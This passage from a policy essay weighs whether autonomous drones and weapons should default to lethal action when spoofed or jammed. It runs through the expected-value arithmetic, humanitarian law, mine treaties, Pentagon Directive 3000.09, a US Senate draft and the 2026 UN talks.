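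Making a drone attack indiscriminately when spoofed does benefit the army using it if spoofing is very expensive (above 21 in this example), and may do so for a while against an enemy who has not yet learned how the drone behaves. An army with a new drone could reasonably expect this benefit to last some weeks. It would then have to change the software before the enemy learned to exploit it, and might discover that it was too late only from its own casualties.

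The calculation also depends on the assumption that holding fire costs nothing. For a gun or drone that protects people, holding fire may cost *K*, and attacking then pays if

s < (V + K) / (V + L).

With *K* = 5, the limit rises to 6/21, or about 29 per cent. For a fixed gun, *s* better represents the chance that whoever approaches is not an attacker. The objection is therefore much stronger for sentry guns and convoy escorts than for drones sent to hunt for targets.

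An owner can also make jamming less effective without a lethal fallback. A drone that can estimate its position well enough without satellites does not have to abort when it loses their signal, and one that loses its link to the operator can still finish an attack on a fixed target that a person approved. Jammers have to transmit, so their enemies can find and attack them. These measures save some of the missions that jamming would otherwise stop, while leaving the checks in place.

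*L* may include more than casualties. The American senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June that an incident could lead a host country to restrict or revoke American access to bases or airspace. Gallego warned that adversaries therefore have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. If that political loss brought *L* to 99, the limit on *s* would fall to 1 per cent.

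### Counting civilian deaths

So far *L* has covered only losses to the owner. But an offset is more likely to move an attack to a village or an empty field than to a friendly base. Suppose that one spoofed attack in ten hits the owner's troops and the other nine hit villagers. If the owner ignores the villagers, the average loss is 2 and the limit on *s* rises from 4.8 to 33 per cent. Counting the villagers' deaths as heavily as the soldiers' brings the limit back down.

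| What the owner counts | Gain if position is true | Loss if spoofed | Attack pays if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own troops, hit in every spoofed attack | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Own troops, hit in one spoofed attack out of ten | 1 | 2 | 33.3% |
| The same, with villagers counted equally | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| The same, with some civilians inside the true box | 0.5 | 20 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the expected harm to civilians nobody knew about halves the value of a strike in the right place. If that harm reached 1, attacking would have no net benefit at any value of *s*.

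International humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a commander cannot make one lawful by showing that its military gain outweighs the villagers' deaths. The law allows such a comparison, known as proportionality, only for an attack directed at a military objective. The commander must then ask whether the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Even if an attack on the trench line passes this test, that does not permit an attack on the village.

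Two other articles of Additional Protocol I come close to requiring a harmless fallback. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A fallback that attacks "any person" once the drone can no longer tell people apart reverses this presumption, and would be very hard to justify anywhere that civilians might be. The articles offer less protection against a fallback limited to armoured vehicles, or against spoofing that nobody noticed, because the mistake would not have "become apparent". The United States has not ratified the Protocol, although it accepts some of its rules as customary law.

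### The rules on sea mines and torpedoes

The idea that a weapon must become harmless when its user loses control of it predates computers. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, and many broke loose and drifted. At the 1907 Hague peace conference, the Chinese delegation said such mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians doing their ordinary work at sea.

Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, which the conference adopted, contains three prohibitions. States may not:

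- lay unanchored automatic contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
- lay anchored automatic contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
- use torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

The rule on anchored mines is the most relevant to the problem of a false position. An anchored mine is tolerable because it stays in a known place that ships can avoid, but this is no longer true once its cable breaks. The cable also provides an independent check on whether the mine is still attached to the seabed, and an enemy cannot fake that check with a radio transmitter.

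If the first rule applied to drones, it would permit a lethal fallback to last up to an hour after the owner lost control. An hour is short for a drifting mine, but the drone with eight munitions in the earlier example could use them all in sixteen minutes. The rule on torpedoes would fit a loitering munition that loses its radar target and widens its search, although a modern torpedo that circles back for a second attempt has arguably not yet missed.

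The convention does not bind drones directly, because it covers only mines and torpedoes at sea. It also made an exception for states that did not yet have mines meeting the standard. These states promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible.

### The 1996 mines protocol

On land, the comparable rules are in the 1996 version of Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. Its technical annex sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

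If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain dangerous after 30 days and up to 10 after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail one time in a hundred and still meet the 120-day limit, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This calculation doesn't hold if a damp batch of components disables both mechanisms together. The protocol avoids the problem by limiting the combined failure rate, which is a better standard than separate limits on each mechanism.

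Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need not meet these figures if they lie in a marked and fenced area that military personnel watch to keep others out. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only to the extent feasible and sets no percentages.

Whether these rules apply to a drone depends on what it is doing. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle is present, near or in contact with it. A drone in flight does not meet this definition, but one that lands beside a road and waits for somebody to walk past arguably does, and would then need a self-destruction mechanism and a back-up. Under these time limits, it could still lawfully stay armed for weeks. The limits restrict how long a weapon stays lethal after its user has left, but do not require it to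 stop when it loses a check.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy addresses this failure much more directly, because it covers drones and limits place as well as time. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) notes that the limit on area was new, since the 2012 version limited only time, and concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

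If a drone loses its link and every reliable source of position, it cannot confirm that it is still in the intended area or contact anyone, so termination is the only option left. On this reading, the directive forbids a fallback that drops the area limit.

The directive's clause on time and area does not clearly forbid a drone from staying inside its area while dropping some other limit. If the drone stops checking what kind of person it sees but stays inside the area, it may still be doing what its commander intended. A reviewer could object that the directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the clause on time and area would not settle the matter.

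A spoofed drone is a different problem because its own data show it inside the area, so nothing prompts it to stop. Other clauses require weapons to work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures, and require designers to make any onboard AI resilient to spoofing. A drone that relied on one civilian satellite receiver should fail a review under these clauses, though the text doesn't specify a particular check.

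The policy section of the 2023 directive contains no rule specifically on lost communications. The cancelled 2012 version had one for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. A person is supposed to choose a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and if the weapon lost communications, it was not to select and attack any that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The rule never covered weapons that the department had approved as fully autonomous.

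The 2023 text requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity matched to the consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties. It also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate weapons that show unintended behaviour. None of these provisions specifies the state a weapon must be in after someone tampers with it, so a mechanism that only reports the intrusion might comply.

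Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from a slightly different group of three before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures expected from adversaries change enough to put it outside its original approval. A drone approved before an enemy had spoofers might therefore need another review. Supervised systems that defend bases against objects such as incoming shells are exempt, but a sentry gun that selects people as targets is not.

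The directive excludes mines and unguided munitions, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Breaking Defense reports that the directive bans no particular weapon and that officials can waive most of the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

### Which version is in force

The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force in December 2026, but its replacement is overdue. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the department does not seem to have published a new version since. Gallego worried that a rushed rewrite would shorten testing. Because the directive is department policy, the administration can loosen its limits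 on time and area without a vote in Congress.

A U.S. Senate committee has proposed writing much of this policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's draft defence bill for 2027, which would codify the review process and require ways for people to intervene in or terminate an operation. The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and the department to collect reports of failures and near misses. Those reports could show how often weapons lose a check in practice, a figure that is much needed but not yet available.

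The draft's "fail-safe mechanisms" are meant to enable manual control, which helps when software misbehaves but the link still works. If an enemy jams the link, nobody can take manual control, so the weapon must be able to reach a harmless state by itself. Unless another provision covers this, a drone could satisfy the fail-safe requirement and still default to lethal action when the link is lost. The House committee's version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon, and in the summer Liang thought final passage of the Senate text was uncertain.

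### The UN talks

The UN text of September 2026 defines autonomous weapons but creates no binding duty to make them harmless. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the experts' report heavily watered down. The same group was more concrete in its 2023 report, which advised states to limit, when necessary, how long, where and on what scale these weapons operate, including by building in self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. That advice would support a ban on most lethal fallbacks, but it was not binding, and "when necessary" left the decision to each state.

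In November the convention's review conference had a chance to start negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count of governments in favour, but according to Jurist that count included governments that were only open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. Since the convention works by consensus, either country could block a mandate to negotiate.

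Løvold, who favours a treaty, says the wording was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and states were only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028.

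Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

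A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would matter more for lethal fallbacks than any safeguard in the mine treaties. In 2021, the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and require human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate them. Under those rules, an instruction to attack any person inside a set area would be unlawful both as a normal order and as a fallback. A fallback against armoured vehicles might meet the limits on target, duration, area and scale, but it would breach the supervision requirement once the weapon lost its link.

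States that want such rules could negotiate them outside the convention, as Løvold urges. Many governments did this when they found the 1996 mines protocol too weak. Within a year and a half they had agreed on the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether for its members, though the United States and Russia never joined.
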